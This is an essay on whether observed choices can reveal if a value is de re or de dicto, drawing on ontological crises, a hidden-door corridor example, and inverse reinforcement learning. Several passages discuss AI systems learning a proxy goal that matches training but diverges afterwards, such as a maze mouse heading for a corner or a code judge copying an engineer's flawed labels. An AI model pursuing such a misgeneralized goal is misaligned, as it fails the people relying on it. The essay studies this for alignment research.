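# Whether behavior can distinguish de re from de dicto values in value learning

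## What de re and de dicto values are, and which discoveries separate them

Philosophers call a value *de re* ("about the thing") if it is aimed at a particular thing or kind of thing, whatever description turns out to be true of it. A value is *de dicto* ("about what is said") if it is aimed at whatever fits a certain description, whichever thing that turns out to be. While a person believes that the thing fits the description, the two values usually lead to the same actions, but later discoveries about the world can make them lead to different ones. To serve the person after such a discovery, a helper, such as a machine that learns preferences from behavior, needs to know which value the person held.

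Suppose Jamal says he wants to marry the prettiest girl in the county. He may be in love with Leila, whom he happens to think the prettiest. The phrase then merely describes her, and he would want to marry her under any other description too. Or he may care about status and want to marry the prettiest girl, whoever she is. Leila then matters to him only because he thinks she is the prettiest. Either way, he courts Leila. If he then discovers that a prettier woman has lived in the county all along, he will stay with Leila if he loves her but leave her if he wants status.

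The same contrast applies to beliefs and expectations. *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis 1979) opens with an example about hearing the patter of feet. In his own house, the philosopher David Lewis expects Bruce, a particular cat, but in someone else's house he might expect a cat without expecting any particular one. Desire works the same way, since a person can want Bruce or just want a cat. Lewis adds that "wanting a cat" is still an incomplete report, because the person might want a cat's company or legal ownership of one. A full statement of a value therefore has to give both the object and the desired relation to it.

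Logicians describe the ambiguity in terms of scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* starts from an example of W. V. Quine's, "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". It can mean that Ralph believes there are spies, or that there is some person whom Ralph believes to be a spy, and only this last would interest the FBI. Jamal's sentence splits in the same way:

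- De dicto: Jamal wants it to be the case that there is an *x* such that *x* is the prettiest and he marries *x*.
- De re: there is an *x*, whom Jamal thinks the prettiest, such that he wants to marry *x*.

One test for the de re sense is whether a different description of the same person can be substituted. If Leila is also the dentist's daughter, then in the de re sense Jamal wants to marry the dentist's daughter, even if he doesn't know what her father does. The encyclopedia distinguishes this test from a grammatical version of the distinction and a metaphysical one, and the three do not always coincide. All three concern reports of what someone believes or wants. The distinction between de re and de dicto values concerns the want itself, and which thing a person's preferences follow as the facts vary.

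Some values are *de se*, or first-person. Lewis analyzes such attitudes as a person ascribing a property to himself, as when Jamal wants to be married. De se attitudes don't reduce to descriptions or to de re attitudes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates with a story of John Perry's. Perry chased a shopper who was leaving a trail of sugar around a supermarket, and he dealt with the torn sack in his own cart only when he realized that he was that shopper.

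### Ontologies, utility functions and crises

An *ontology* is the set of objects, kinds and properties an agent uses to model the world. A *utility function* assigns a number to each state that the ontology allows, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. The agent also has *credences*, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. In the standard picture, it picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in that outcome.

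In these terms the two readings of a value are two utility functions. Let *a* be the particular thing, let *D(w)* be whatever fits the description in state *w*, and let *g(x, w)* measure how things stand with *x* in that state (1 if Jamal marries *x*, say, and 0 if he does not). Then:

- De re: *U(w) = g(a, w)*
- De dicto: *U(w) = g(D(w), w)*

The two functions give the same number in every state where *D(w)* is *a*. They can differ only in states where something else fits the description or nothing does. If nothing fits, the de dicto function is undefined until someone adds a clause for that state. A *divergence case* is a possible situation in which the two readings rank the options differently.

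All this assumes that *a* and *D* still make sense in the agent's current model of the world, but they may not. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) named this problem an *ontological crisis*, which occurs when an agent replaces its ontology and its old goal has no clear meaning in the new one. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it no longer has an obvious way to score a state.

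Wei Dai's essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a more everyday example. A robot collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model of the world that contains coins, furniture, people and pets. A prankster upgrades the model to particle physics. The robot's utility function takes everyday objects as inputs, and the new model contains none, so the robot crashes. Dai observes that people avoid this problem by keeping their everyday ontology of self, other people and inert matter, and consulting physics only in limited circumstances. This lets them use physics without deciding which patterns of particles constitute pain.

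An agent that cares only about its own sense data avoids the problem, since the set of possible sensory inputs stays the same however its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's designers care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

A *discovery* here is a change of belief or ontology that shows that the valued thing does not fit the description, or that nothing does. It need not change the agent's ontology. Jamal's ontology already contained women and degrees of prettiness, so the news only shifts his credences about who is prettiest. Other discoveries introduce a possibility that the agent had not considered at all. This earlier *unawareness* differs from low credence because an unaware agent has no credence to revise.

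### Four kinds of discovery

Discoveries can pull the two readings apart in four ways.

| Discovery | What comes to light | De re value | De dicto value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identity | Another thing fits the description | Stays with the original thing | Moves to the thing that fits |
| Reduction | The thing lacks a feature that people ascribed to it | Usually stays with the thing | Survives only if the description leaves out the missing feature |
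| Splitting | Two things had passed for one | Open between one and both, unless the person had dealings with only one | Goes to whichever of them fits |
| Elimination | There was no such thing | Has no object | Has no object, but would acquire one if something fitting turned up |

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), an earlier master's thesis in philosophy, sorts cases by how hard it is to carry a goal from an old model to a new one. In the easy cases, a "bridge law" equates an old category with a new one. Harder are cases of multiple realizability, where one old category corresponds to many new ones, as pain may correspond to different brain states in a human and a chimpanzee. The hardest are cases of incommensurability, where the old and new concepts have no logical relation. This scheme suits an engineer who has to translate the goal, but for finding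 out what someone values, it helps more to ask what happens to the thing and to the description.

Mistaken identity separates de re from de dicto values clearly, because after the discovery each value still has an object and the objects differ. The converse mistake, taking one thing for two, separates them less clearly. In another of Quine's stories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, Ralph knows a man named Ortcutt both as the respected mayor and as a figure in a trench coat he saw sneaking about at night. He believes that the man in the coat is a spy but does not believe that the mayor is. Quine concluded that it makes no sense to say Ralph believes Ortcutt is a spy without specifying a way of picking Ortcutt out. Philosophers in Bertrand Russell's tradition reject that conclusion and hold that a belief can have the man himself as a constituent.

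The same puzzle arises for wants. Ralph may want the man in the coat arrested and the mayor re-elected, and which want he acts on depends on whether he recognizes the person in front of him as the man in the coat or as the mayor. So even someone with a de re value recognizes the thing by some appearance or description, and acts on the value only when he recognizes it. Relying on a description is therefore weak evidence that the value is de dicto.

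**Reduction** is where the de re reading does its most useful work. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on a reference site that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began, supposes that people value warmth out in the world and not just the feeling of it, much as they want their friends to be happy and not merely to seem so. Scientists then prove that heat is disordered kinetic energy, the jostling of particles. If the value was aimed at whatever was present in warm water and summer air, it was aimed at kinetic energy all along, and there is as much of that as before. If it was aimed at "warmth, a basic quality that does not consist of anything else", it has no object anywhere in the universe. (Yudkowsky argues that people should go on valuing heat, which is a claim about the right response and leaves open what they valued beforehand.)

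A looser description of heat, such as "whatever melts ice and makes skin feel warm", still fits kinetic energy, so someone with that de dicto value ends up valuing the same thing as the de re valuer. Reduction therefore separates de re values only from *strict* de dicto values, and an observer has to choose among many hypotheses, one for each description the person might have had in mind.

The LessWrong article *ontology identification* describes a case where strictness arises by accident. Programmers who know chemistry but not nuclear physics build an agent to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which they define as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. The agent treats atoms as basic objects. When it finds evidence of nuclear physics, the commonsense response is to equate a carbon atom with a nucleus that contains six protons, and carry on. But suppose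 the agent can consider only hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms. The simplest such hypothesis that fits the evidence is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the agent its sense data. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer, with consequences that are hard to predict.

Such an agent gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks. According to the article, the agent behaves exactly like one that is indifferent to everything that happens in such universes. We therefore can't tell from this behavior whether the agent is unable to believe in quarks or values only things that fit a strict description.

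A de re value for the stuff in the programmers' sample diamonds would have referred to that stuff throughout. But the agent would still have needed a way to find it in its new model, and the de re reading doesn't provide one. Sometimes there is also no clear answer about what in the new model corresponds to the old thing. Pärnpuu, following the philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend, notes that Newton's mechanics and Einstein's relativity both account well for the motion of the planets but use logically unrelated concepts. In such cases, it may be unclear whether the new theory describes the old thing (reduction) or has replaced it (elimination), since there is no sharp boundary between the two.

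Reduction can lead to **splitting**, where one valued category turns out to be two. Arbital gives the example of people who had lumped together the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one valued "warmth". A de dicto value applies to whatever fits its wording, so "whatever feels hot" covers both, while "whatever warms a room" covers only the fire. If the person had only ever sat by fires, a de re value clearly stays with fires, which makes this a divergence case when the rival hypothesis is "whatever feels hot". If the person had enjoyed both, the de re reading leaves open whether both count or only one was the real object of the value.

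The diamond-making agent faces the same question when it learns about neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the agent's old goal doesn't specify whether a diamond made of it counts. It is more obvious that someone has to decide the answer when *ontology identification* is applied to chimpanzees, which have some of the mental parts of a typical person and lack others. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of those parts also decides how much chimpanzees matter, whether or not they meant to.

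**Elimination** is the discovery that the valued thing does not exist, so there is nothing to re-identify. Pärnpuu discusses "warrantless goals" and gives the example of an agent whose goal is to find his sister, when he has no sister. The goal was never about a particular woman, so strictly speaking it was never de re, even if the agent thought it was. The de dicto goal has no object either, but if he turned out to have a half-sister, it would apply to her because she would fit the description.

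Pärnpuu's example of witches is a sharper test. No woman ever worked black magic, but witch-hunters took real women for witches. A hunter who hated those particular women can go on hating them after he stops believing in witchcraft, but one who hated whoever works black magic has nobody left to hate. Pärnpuu concedes that pre-nuclear physics was also false in a way, and that witches and atoms might therefore differ only in degree. Still, a law can connect the old atoms with the new ones, and it is hard to see what could connect "witches cause diseases" with "bacteria and viruses cause diseases".

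How much an ontology changes is a poor guide to what happens to a value. Loss of religious faith is a common example of an ontological crisis, but in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* Dai doubts that it is a severe one. Removing the gods from a world of gods, self, other people and matter changes it far less than replacing it with a world of particles would. A commenter on the essay thinks it is much harder to deal with finding that something isn't real than with finding that it isn't fundamental. They can both be right, because Dai is comparing ontologies and the commenter is looking at what happens to the value. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who helps the poor, attends church and then loses her faith. She can carry on if what she valued was helping the poor, but if she valued doing whatever God commands, she no longer has anything to do, even though little else in her world has changed.

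### The corridor with a hidden door

De Blanc illustrates ontological crises with a corridor small enough to analyze completely. An agent believes the corridor is a row of four cells. It can move one cell left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five cells.

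De Blanc thinks it most plausible that the agent should still stand at the right end, and his method for translating utility functions gives that result. He says that, "stretching plausibility a bit", the agent might instead stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than expected.

This corridor does not separate a de re value from a de dicto one. The agent can see when it is at the right end, so whenever it reached its goal it really was in the last cell. It had miscounted the middle of the corridor as two cells instead of three. With the numbering corrected, the cell it has always stood in is cell 5, which is also the rightmost cell. The option of stopping one step short comes from a different description, "the fourth cell from the left", which the agent wrongly believed its usual cell fit, so that option does not bring in a de re value either.

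Only a mistake about the right end of the corridor can separate the two readings. Suppose the agent knows about four cells, but the wall to the right of cell 4 is a hidden door with a fifth cell behind it. While the door is shut, everything happens as the four-cell model predicts. The agent sees a right end when it stands in cell 4, and it stays put if it pushes right. So far it has gone to cell 4 at every opportunity and remained there, and now the door opens.

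If the agent's value is de re, aimed at the cell where it has always stood, it assigns utility 1 to cell 4 and 0 to every other cell, both before and after the discovery, so it stays where it is. If its value is de dicto, aimed at the rightmost cell, it learns that it has never reached its goal and walks through the door to cell 5.

The discovery corrects a case of mistaken identity and enlarges the agent's ontology. Afterwards, the de re and de dicto readings each have a definite object, so the case doesn't raise questions about strict descriptions or split kinds. In the basic version, the agent is unaware of the fifth cell. An agent with a credence of 0.01 that the wall is a door differs because it can plan for that possibility.

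While the door is still shut and nobody has noticed it, what evidence could an observer use to tell whether the agent wants cell 4 or the rightmost cell?

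## Why choices made before a discovery usually fit both readings

While the door stays shut and unnoticed, the agent's ordinary choices give the observer nothing to go on. The agent walks to cell 4 on either reading, because it believes that cell 4 is the rightmost. The same holds for choices that nobody has offered it yet, such as whether to cross a cold patch of floor to get there. The argument for this has three premises:

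1. Both readings assign the same utility to an outcome whenever the thing fits the description.
2. Before the discovery, the agent has never thought of the states in which the thing fails to fit the description, or gives them negligible credence.
3. The agent's choices depend only on expected utility, calculated with the agent's own credences.

If all three hold, both readings predict the same choice from every set of options, or from nearly every set if the credence is small but not zero.

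### The exact match

A state *w* specifies everything the agent's act does not affect. For now, we assume this includes whether the thing fits the description. If *p(w)* is the agent's credence in *w* and *U(A, w)* is the utility of doing *A* in *w*, then *A*'s expected utility is the sum of *p(w) U(A, w)* over all the states the agent considers.

If the agent gives zero credence to every state in which the thing fails to fit the description, those states add nothing to an act's expected utility. In all other states the utilities are the same on both readings, so every act has the same expected utility on both. The agent will then rank any set of options the same way on either reading, and will give up the same things and run the same risks to get what it wants.

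An agent's expected-utility sum has no terms for states the agent is unaware of. In de Blanc's four-cell corridor, the de dicto goal of standing at the right end and the de re goal of standing in cell 4 assign the cells the same utilities: 0, 0, 0 and 1. The two goals become different functions only when someone adds an entry for a fifth cell.

Watching for longer before the discovery doesn't help. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on fixing an AI system's values in advance, makes a related point. Developers might train a system to value "transparency", meaning clear explanations of its reasoning, and later run into a distinction nobody had drawn when they trained it. The paper argues that new preference data won't solve the problem, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems right for data collected before anyone has drawn the distinction. People can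 say which side of it they are on only after that discovery.

People who train AI systems face a similar ambiguity when they try to predict which goal a system will learn from its rewards. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every condition that training covers. In one of their examples, a system learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels, which are all correct. "Give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" fit the training equally well, but they diverge on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to catch. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method is indifferent between all the systems that do best in such an environment, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside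 the training conditions. Similarly, an observer who accepts any value that fits Jamal's choices so far may settle on one that fails to match his later choices.

### Matched pairs of values

The premise about equal utilities may seem false in Jamal's case, because an observer could probably tell whether he loves Leila or wants status long before a prettier woman turns up. A man in love would sit with Leila when she is ill, while a man who wants status would show her off at parties.

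The observer could, but the difference lies in what Jamal wants to do with the woman (the function *g* in the two formulas), not in whether he is after Leila or the prettiest girl. He could want any such relation with either one. A man might want to cherish and nurse the prettiest girl in the county, whoever she is, and until the discovery he would behave exactly like the man who loves Leila. The proof applies to pairs like this one, in which *g* is the same for both men.

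Few men want that, though, so an observer who knows this can learn something from the bedside visits. The visits fit both members of the matched pair equally well, but they are better evidence of love than of status-seeking, and love is usually de re. The inference depends on knowing how values cluster in other people, so it will be weak for unusual people and for values that nobody has studied.

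In the comments on *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, a forum post about copying human values into machines, one commenter thought that a robot watching a person try to get a cookie would learn that this person should get a cookie, and saw no real problem for learning from behavior. The reply was that the robot must also know why the person wants the cookie, because the desire depends on how hungry the person is and how healthy the cookie is, and it competes with other goals. Knowing the reasons would rule out some readings. But a reason can also be de re or de dicto, since the person may want sugar or may want whatever will stop the hunger.

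### When the agent has doubts

People are seldom certain that the thing they want fits their description of it. Let *e* be the agent's credence that it does not. The de re and de dicto readings can assign different utilities to the same act only in states where the description doesn't fit. Suppose that in each of those states the two utilities differ by at most *K*. Let *V(A)* be the expected utility of act *A* on the de re reading, and *W(A)* its expected utility on the de dicto reading. Then *V(A)* and *W(A)* differ by at most *eK*, and the same bound holds for any other act *B*.

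The quantity that decides a choice is the lead of one act over another. The difference between *A*'s lead on one reading and its lead on the other is

*[W(A) − W(B)] − [V(A) − V(B)] = [W(A) − V(A)] − [W(B) − V(B)]*

Each bracket on the right lies between −*eK* and *eK*, so the whole expression lies between −2*eK* and 2*eK*.

With *e* = 0.02 and *K* = 10, the limit is 2 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.4. If one act leads by more than 0.4 on either reading, it also leads on the other, and the observer can't tell from the choice which reading is right. The units are arbitrary, so the limit matters only as a fraction of *K*. If marrying the right woman is worth 10 to Jamal, the best act can differ between the two readings only when its lead is less than a twenty-fifth of that.

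The corridor shows that nobody can tighten this bound. Say that standing in the cell it wants is worth 10 to the agent, and that it gives credence 0.02 to the end wall's being a door that a hard shove would open, sending the agent through to cell 5. The expected utilities are:

| | Stay in cell 4 | Shove the wall |
|---|---|---|
| De re | 10 | 9.8 |
| De dicto | 9.8 | 10 |

Staying scores 0.2 higher than shoving on the de re reading and 0.2 lower on the de dicto reading, a difference of 0.4. If shoving also hurts, and this lowers its score by 1, staying scores 1.2 higher on the de re reading and 0.8 higher on the de dicto reading, so the agent stays either way.

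*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result in machine learning. It describes a mouse that learns to search mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner. If total reward ranges from 0 to 1 and only a fraction α of the training mazes distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner", a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. Training that stops at any policy within ε of the best can therefore produce this mouse whenever α is no larger than ε. The slack comes from imperfect training in this theorem and from the size of the agent's other motives in the corridor, but in both, the cases where the two goals diverge are too rare to matter.

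As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also propose letting an adversary choose the mazes in which the mouse does worst compared with the best possible policy. The adversary moves the cheese away from the corner until the mouse follows the cheese. This works only if the trainer can produce distinguishing mazes and reward the right behavior in them, and they note that other assumptions may be necessary if no such maze is available before deployment. Someone who watches a person before a discovery usually has no distinguishing case available either.

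### Choices that escape the bound

Near ties are an exception. If an agent loses nothing by shoving the wall and has the slightest suspicion of a door, it will shove on the de dicto reading and refrain on the de re reading. An observer could therefore learn a lot, in principle, from choices in which little is at stake. But boredom or a sore shoulder can tip a near tie as easily as a 2% suspicion can, and the observer would have to know all the agent's other motives to within 0.4 to rule out such explanations.

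The two readings can also predict different choices when the stakes are very high, because the bound grows with *K*. Suppose a mother gives credence 0.02 to a mix-up in the maternity ward, and *K* is 1,000 for her. The bound is then 40, so even a large decision, such as whether to emigrate, could depend on whether she values the child she is raising or whichever child she gave birth to.

The proof also assumed that nothing the agent does affects whether the thing fits the description. If acts *A* and *B* lead to a mismatch with probabilities *e_A* and *e_B*, the bound becomes (*e_A* + *e_B*)*K*, which may be large even for an agent who is certain of the present facts. Suppose Jamal is engaged to Leila and is certain that she is the prettiest girl in the county. The council asks him whether a modeling agency should open an office there before the wedding. He has no reason to mind if he loves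 Leila, but if he wants to marry whoever is prettiest, he will object because the agency might bring in someone prettier. This still requires him to have thought of that possibility. I think this exception is the most useful of the three in everyday life, since people can often influence what will fit a description later.

Bets and advance instructions about a discovery can distinguish the two readings because an observer can design them so that the options differ only in cases where the readings diverge. Nothing else can then outweigh that difference.

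### Never thinking of the door and ruling it out

An agent that has never thought of a door and an agent that has considered one and ruled it out both make choices that fit the two readings exactly. Economists have asked whether behavior can distinguish these two agents, and Schipper (2009) argues in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* that it can. An event is *null* for a person if she is indifferent between any two acts that differ only in what happens if the event occurs. If she gives the event zero credence, it is null but its negation isn't, whereas if she is unaware of the event, both are null.

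Schipper's example is the buyer of a firm that may face a lawsuit. Contract 1 is worth 80 to the buyer with a lawsuit and 100 without one. Contract 2 is worth 100 either way. Contract 3 is worth 100 with a lawsuit and 80 without one. A buyer certain there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but prefers contract 2 to contract 3. A buyer who has overlooked the clause about lawsuits sees a payoff of 100 in all three, so she is indifferent among them.

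But reading the contracts may draw her attention to the lawsuit. Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, objects that asking someone to rank bets on an event necessarily makes her aware of it. Schipper accepts that an experiment can remove the unawareness it is meant to measure, but thinks the subject's choices may still show that she had been unaware. The buyer might choose *f* over *g* and *g* over *h*, then notice the clause while she studies *h*, and choose *h* over *f*. When offered *f* and *g* again, she now chooses *g*. The observer can infer from this one-time cycle that she had been unaware of something, but not what it was.

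The difference between zero credence and unawareness matters when an observer asks the agent about the door. The question "What if that wall were a door?" is not evidence that it is one, so an agent with zero credence should carry on as before. An unaware agent may start to take the possibility seriously, and its choices may then begin to depend on which value it has. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) models this sort of change in procurement. A buyer who has never thought of certain high costs offers contracts that no high-cost supplier would accept. If the supplier mentions the possibility before the buyer draws up the contracts, the buyer designs a different menu. Asking about an unconsidered possibility is therefore also an intervention that slightly changes the agent being studied.

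Li separates two kinds of unawareness, and one of them closely resembles the agent's situation in the corridor. Suppose Bob accepts a bet on rain without having thought of earthquakes. He may mean the bet to hold whatever else happens, which Li calls pure unawareness, or he may tacitly assume that there will be no earthquake, which Li calls partial unawareness. In her example of a tacit assumption that causes trouble, Alex draws from an urn of red, black and white balls but doesn't know about the red ones. He accepts a bet that pays him $10 for black and costs him $10 for white. When he learns about the red balls, it is unclear what he had agreed to. If he is color-blind, he had been counting red as a win if it looks black to him, or as a loss if it looks white. Li finds no general rule for the right way to extend such a bet.

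The goal of standing at the right end needs extending in the same way once there is a fifth cell. A fact about Alex's eyesight settles his case. A similar fact about how the agent recognizes the right end probably would not settle what it values, since de re valuers also rely on descriptions.

A person can also be in between, suspecting that she has missed something but unable to say what. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models such an agent by giving her, for each action, a probability that it will lead to a surprise. She also has a guess at what surprises are worth, but can't picture the world after one. She might avoid shoving walls out of general caution, but this would reveal her value only if the two readings led to different guesses about what a surprise is worth. It is hard to see why they would when she has no idea whether the surprise would concern the corridor.

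### Dispositions toward an unimagined door

The argument so far concerns the choices an agent makes from the menus it faces. In a wider sense, behavior also includes dispositions, or what someone would do in circumstances that may never arise. Two people could make the same choices all their lives and still have different dispositions.

Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, use dispositions to work out what a desire is for. Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. She doesn't drink it and isn't disposed to. Under Grant and Phillips-Brown's principle about desire, if drinking milk, in any way at all, is exactly what would satisfy one of Millie's desires, then she is disposed to do whatever she believes will result in her drinking milk. She isn't so disposed, but she does want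 to drink milk, so only some ways of drinking milk must satisfy that desire.

One objection is that Millie *is* disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but a stronger wish not to be sick holds her back. People do have dispositions that are blocked in this way. Portia wants a Porsche, finds it attractive, and would buy one if it wouldn't ruin her. But Millie finds nothing attractive in sour, lumpy milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown add the case of Trina, who wants a tree in her backyard by tonight to hide her neighbor's plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*. She believes that the only trees available are bonsais. She wouldn't mind if somebody planted one, but she makes no effort to get one. No competing wish is holding her back, so the objection fails for her even if it succeeds for Millie.

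Millie's case shows that two values can lead to the same past choices but different dispositions. Someone who had only ever seen her drink fresh milk couldn't tell whether any milk would do, yet she was presumably disposed to refuse spoiled milk before she knew about the carton in the refrigerator. The principle doesn't help in the corridor, though, because it concerns what the agent *believes* will satisfy its desire. An agent that wants the rightmost cell believes it will get there by going to cell 4, so it has the same disposition as an agent that wants cell 4. To find a difference, the observer has to ask what the agent would do if it came to believe that the door exists.

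The observer also can't tell the readings apart by whether the agent seems content. The agent settles down in cell 4 on either reading, even though on the de dicto reading it hasn't got what it wants. In *Desire and Satisfaction*, Shaw (2019) distinguishes whether a desire's content has come true from whether the desire has run its normal course, and cites a joke of Wittgenstein's against treating whatever ends a desire as its object. If a punch in the stomach takes away my appetite for an apple, it doesn't follow that I wanted the punch.

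There is a good case that someone who has never conceived of the hidden door already has a disposition about it. Salt is soluble even if it never meets water, and Millie would refuse milk that smelled foul because of a chemical nobody has invented yet. Friedl and colleagues formalize this view by defining an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every possible shift in its environment. Two systems that behave alike throughout training but differ elsewhere are therefore different agents even during training. On this view, the corridor agent's response to the door already exists, but the observer hasn't seen it.

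But the map covers only shifts in variables that the model already contains, and the door adds a new cell. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers agree on what the variables are, and they leave mismatched ontologies to future work. Millie can respond to an unheard-of chemical because she already has a nose that reacts to foul smells, whereas the agent's four utilities don't cover cell 5, so it needs a procedure for extending them. If its designers built one in, as de Blanc proposes, the agent does have a disposition, but it may reflect the procedure more than the original goal.

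People presumably have procedures of this kind too, and the results may depend on how they hear the news. A woman might walk through a door if she hears that it leads to "the rest of the corridor", but stay where she is if she hears that it leads to "the room next door". She then has a different disposition for each way of finding out, and neither is more truly her disposition about the door. If she would do the same however she found out, her disposition is much better evidence about her value. So the choices people make before a discovery fit both readings equally well, but we can't infer that all their dispositions do.

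### Why assuming rationality does not break the tie

A more general doubt about inferring values from behavior is easy to confuse with this one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward function into a policy. They point out that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. An agent that walks to cell 4 may want to be there and plan well, or it may hate cell 4 and always choose the actions that do worst by its own reward function.

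Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because the simplest pairs of planner and reward function include absurd ones, such as an agent that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. For any sensible pair, there is another of similar complexity with the opposite reward function and a planner that reverses it. They conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about people's rationality or their rewards that observation can't supply.

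Suppose the observer does so and assumes that the agent is rational. This rules out the agent that hates cell 4 and the agent that wants nothing. The de re and de dicto readings both remain possible, because the agent's choices are perfectly rational on either. They are also about equally simple, since "cell 4" and "the rightmost cell" are both short descriptions, and which is shorter depends on the language.

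Armstrong and Mindermann's problem may remain even if the observer watches the agent in a great many environments. The tie between these two readings is in one respect easier to break. If the agent is rational, the observer can tell whether it wants cell 4 or the rightmost cell by seeing what it does when the door opens, but can't see that until the discovery has happened.

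## What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

This is consistent with some theorems in *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the study of how to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. These theorems show that an observer who watches an agent in a few well-chosen environments can recover what it wants almost completely, but they assume that the agent knows which environment it is in. An agent that has never noticed the door doesn't know that.

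### From behavior back to reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, and a machine learns by trial and error to earn a lot of reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a learner instead watches behavior and infers the reward function. Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. In one of its examples, researchers inferred travelers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. In another, economists estimated what Danes want from cars while the tax on new ones was very high, and used the result to predict the effects of lower taxes.

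The learner describes the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which has these parts:

- *States* describe the situation at one moment, such as "in cell 3".
- *Actions* are the things the agent can do, such as stepping left or right.
- A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action.
- A *reward function* gives each state a number. In some versions the number also depends on the action or on the next state.
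- A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A reward *t* steps away counts for only γ to the power *t* of its full size.

A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward from any starting state.

To infer a reward from a policy, the learner also needs a *behavioral model*, an assumption about how the agent's reward produces its policy. The simplest model is that the agent behaves optimally. *Boltzmann rationality* allows for mistakes. Let *Q(s, a)* be the expected total of discounted rewards if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and behaves optimally from then on. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*βQ(s, a)*), so mistakes that lose more expected reward are rarer, and a larger *β* means fewer mistakes overall. In a third common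 model, the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, as measured by their entropy.

The learner considers candidate reward functions, computes the policy that each would produce, and keeps the candidates whose policies match the behavior it observes. Computing these policies requires a transition function. In standard IRL, the learner uses its own and assumes that the agent plans with the same one.

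### Why many rewards fit one policy

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three reasons why a learner can't read the reward off the behavior:

- If every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward fits anything the agent does.
- Adding the same number to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, never changes which policies are optimal. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 express the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
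- Rewards that express different preferences can have the same optimal policy in the environment where the learner is watching. An agent will walk to the right end of the four-cell corridor and stay there if the cells are worth 0, 0, 0 and 1, but also if they are worth 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

Amin and Singh call the ambiguities about constants and units *representational*. No amount of observation removes them, but Amin and Singh consider them superficial. They call the ambiguity between different preferences *experimental*, and observing the agent in another environment can reduce it.

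For an optimal agent in a known environment, Ng and Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000, found an exact test of whether a reward fits. Let *P_π* be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and *P_a* the matrix when it takes action *a* in every state. The reward vector *R* fits the policy if and only if, for every action *a*,

*(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0*

in every state. In other words, the agent must never be able to gain by taking action *a* once and then going back to its policy. These conditions are linear in *R*, so if two rewards pass the test, any weighted average of them passes too. If the de re and de dicto rewards both fit, so does a mixture of three parts attachment to cell 4 and one part desire for the rightmost cell. The learner therefore has a continuous range of hypotheses to choose from, even if it considers only these two motives.

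### What other environments reveal

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that a person brings the same background values, such as staying healthy and obeying the law, to every task from getting coffee to driving to work. Each task adds its own reward, which the learner knows. They prove that two background rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every environment, whatever task reward the learner adds, exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state. The scale of the background reward is no longer arbitrary, because someone whose background values are twice as strong will give up more task reward for them.

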